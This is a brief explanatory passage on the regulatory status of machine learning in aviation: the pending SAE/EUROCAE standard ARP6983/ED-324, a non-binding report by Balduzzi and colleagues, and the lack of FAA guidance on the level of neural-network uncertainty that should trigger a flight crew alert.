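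SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have a joint group working on a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Torens and colleagues still described it as a future document in 2025, and it is unclear whether the two bodies have since published it.

The report by Balduzzi and colleagues was meant to inform US certification policy, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. An American applicant who decides to alert the crew still has to follow the FAA's existing rule and guidance on flight crew alerts, which don't specify how uncertain a neural network has to be before the alert appears.
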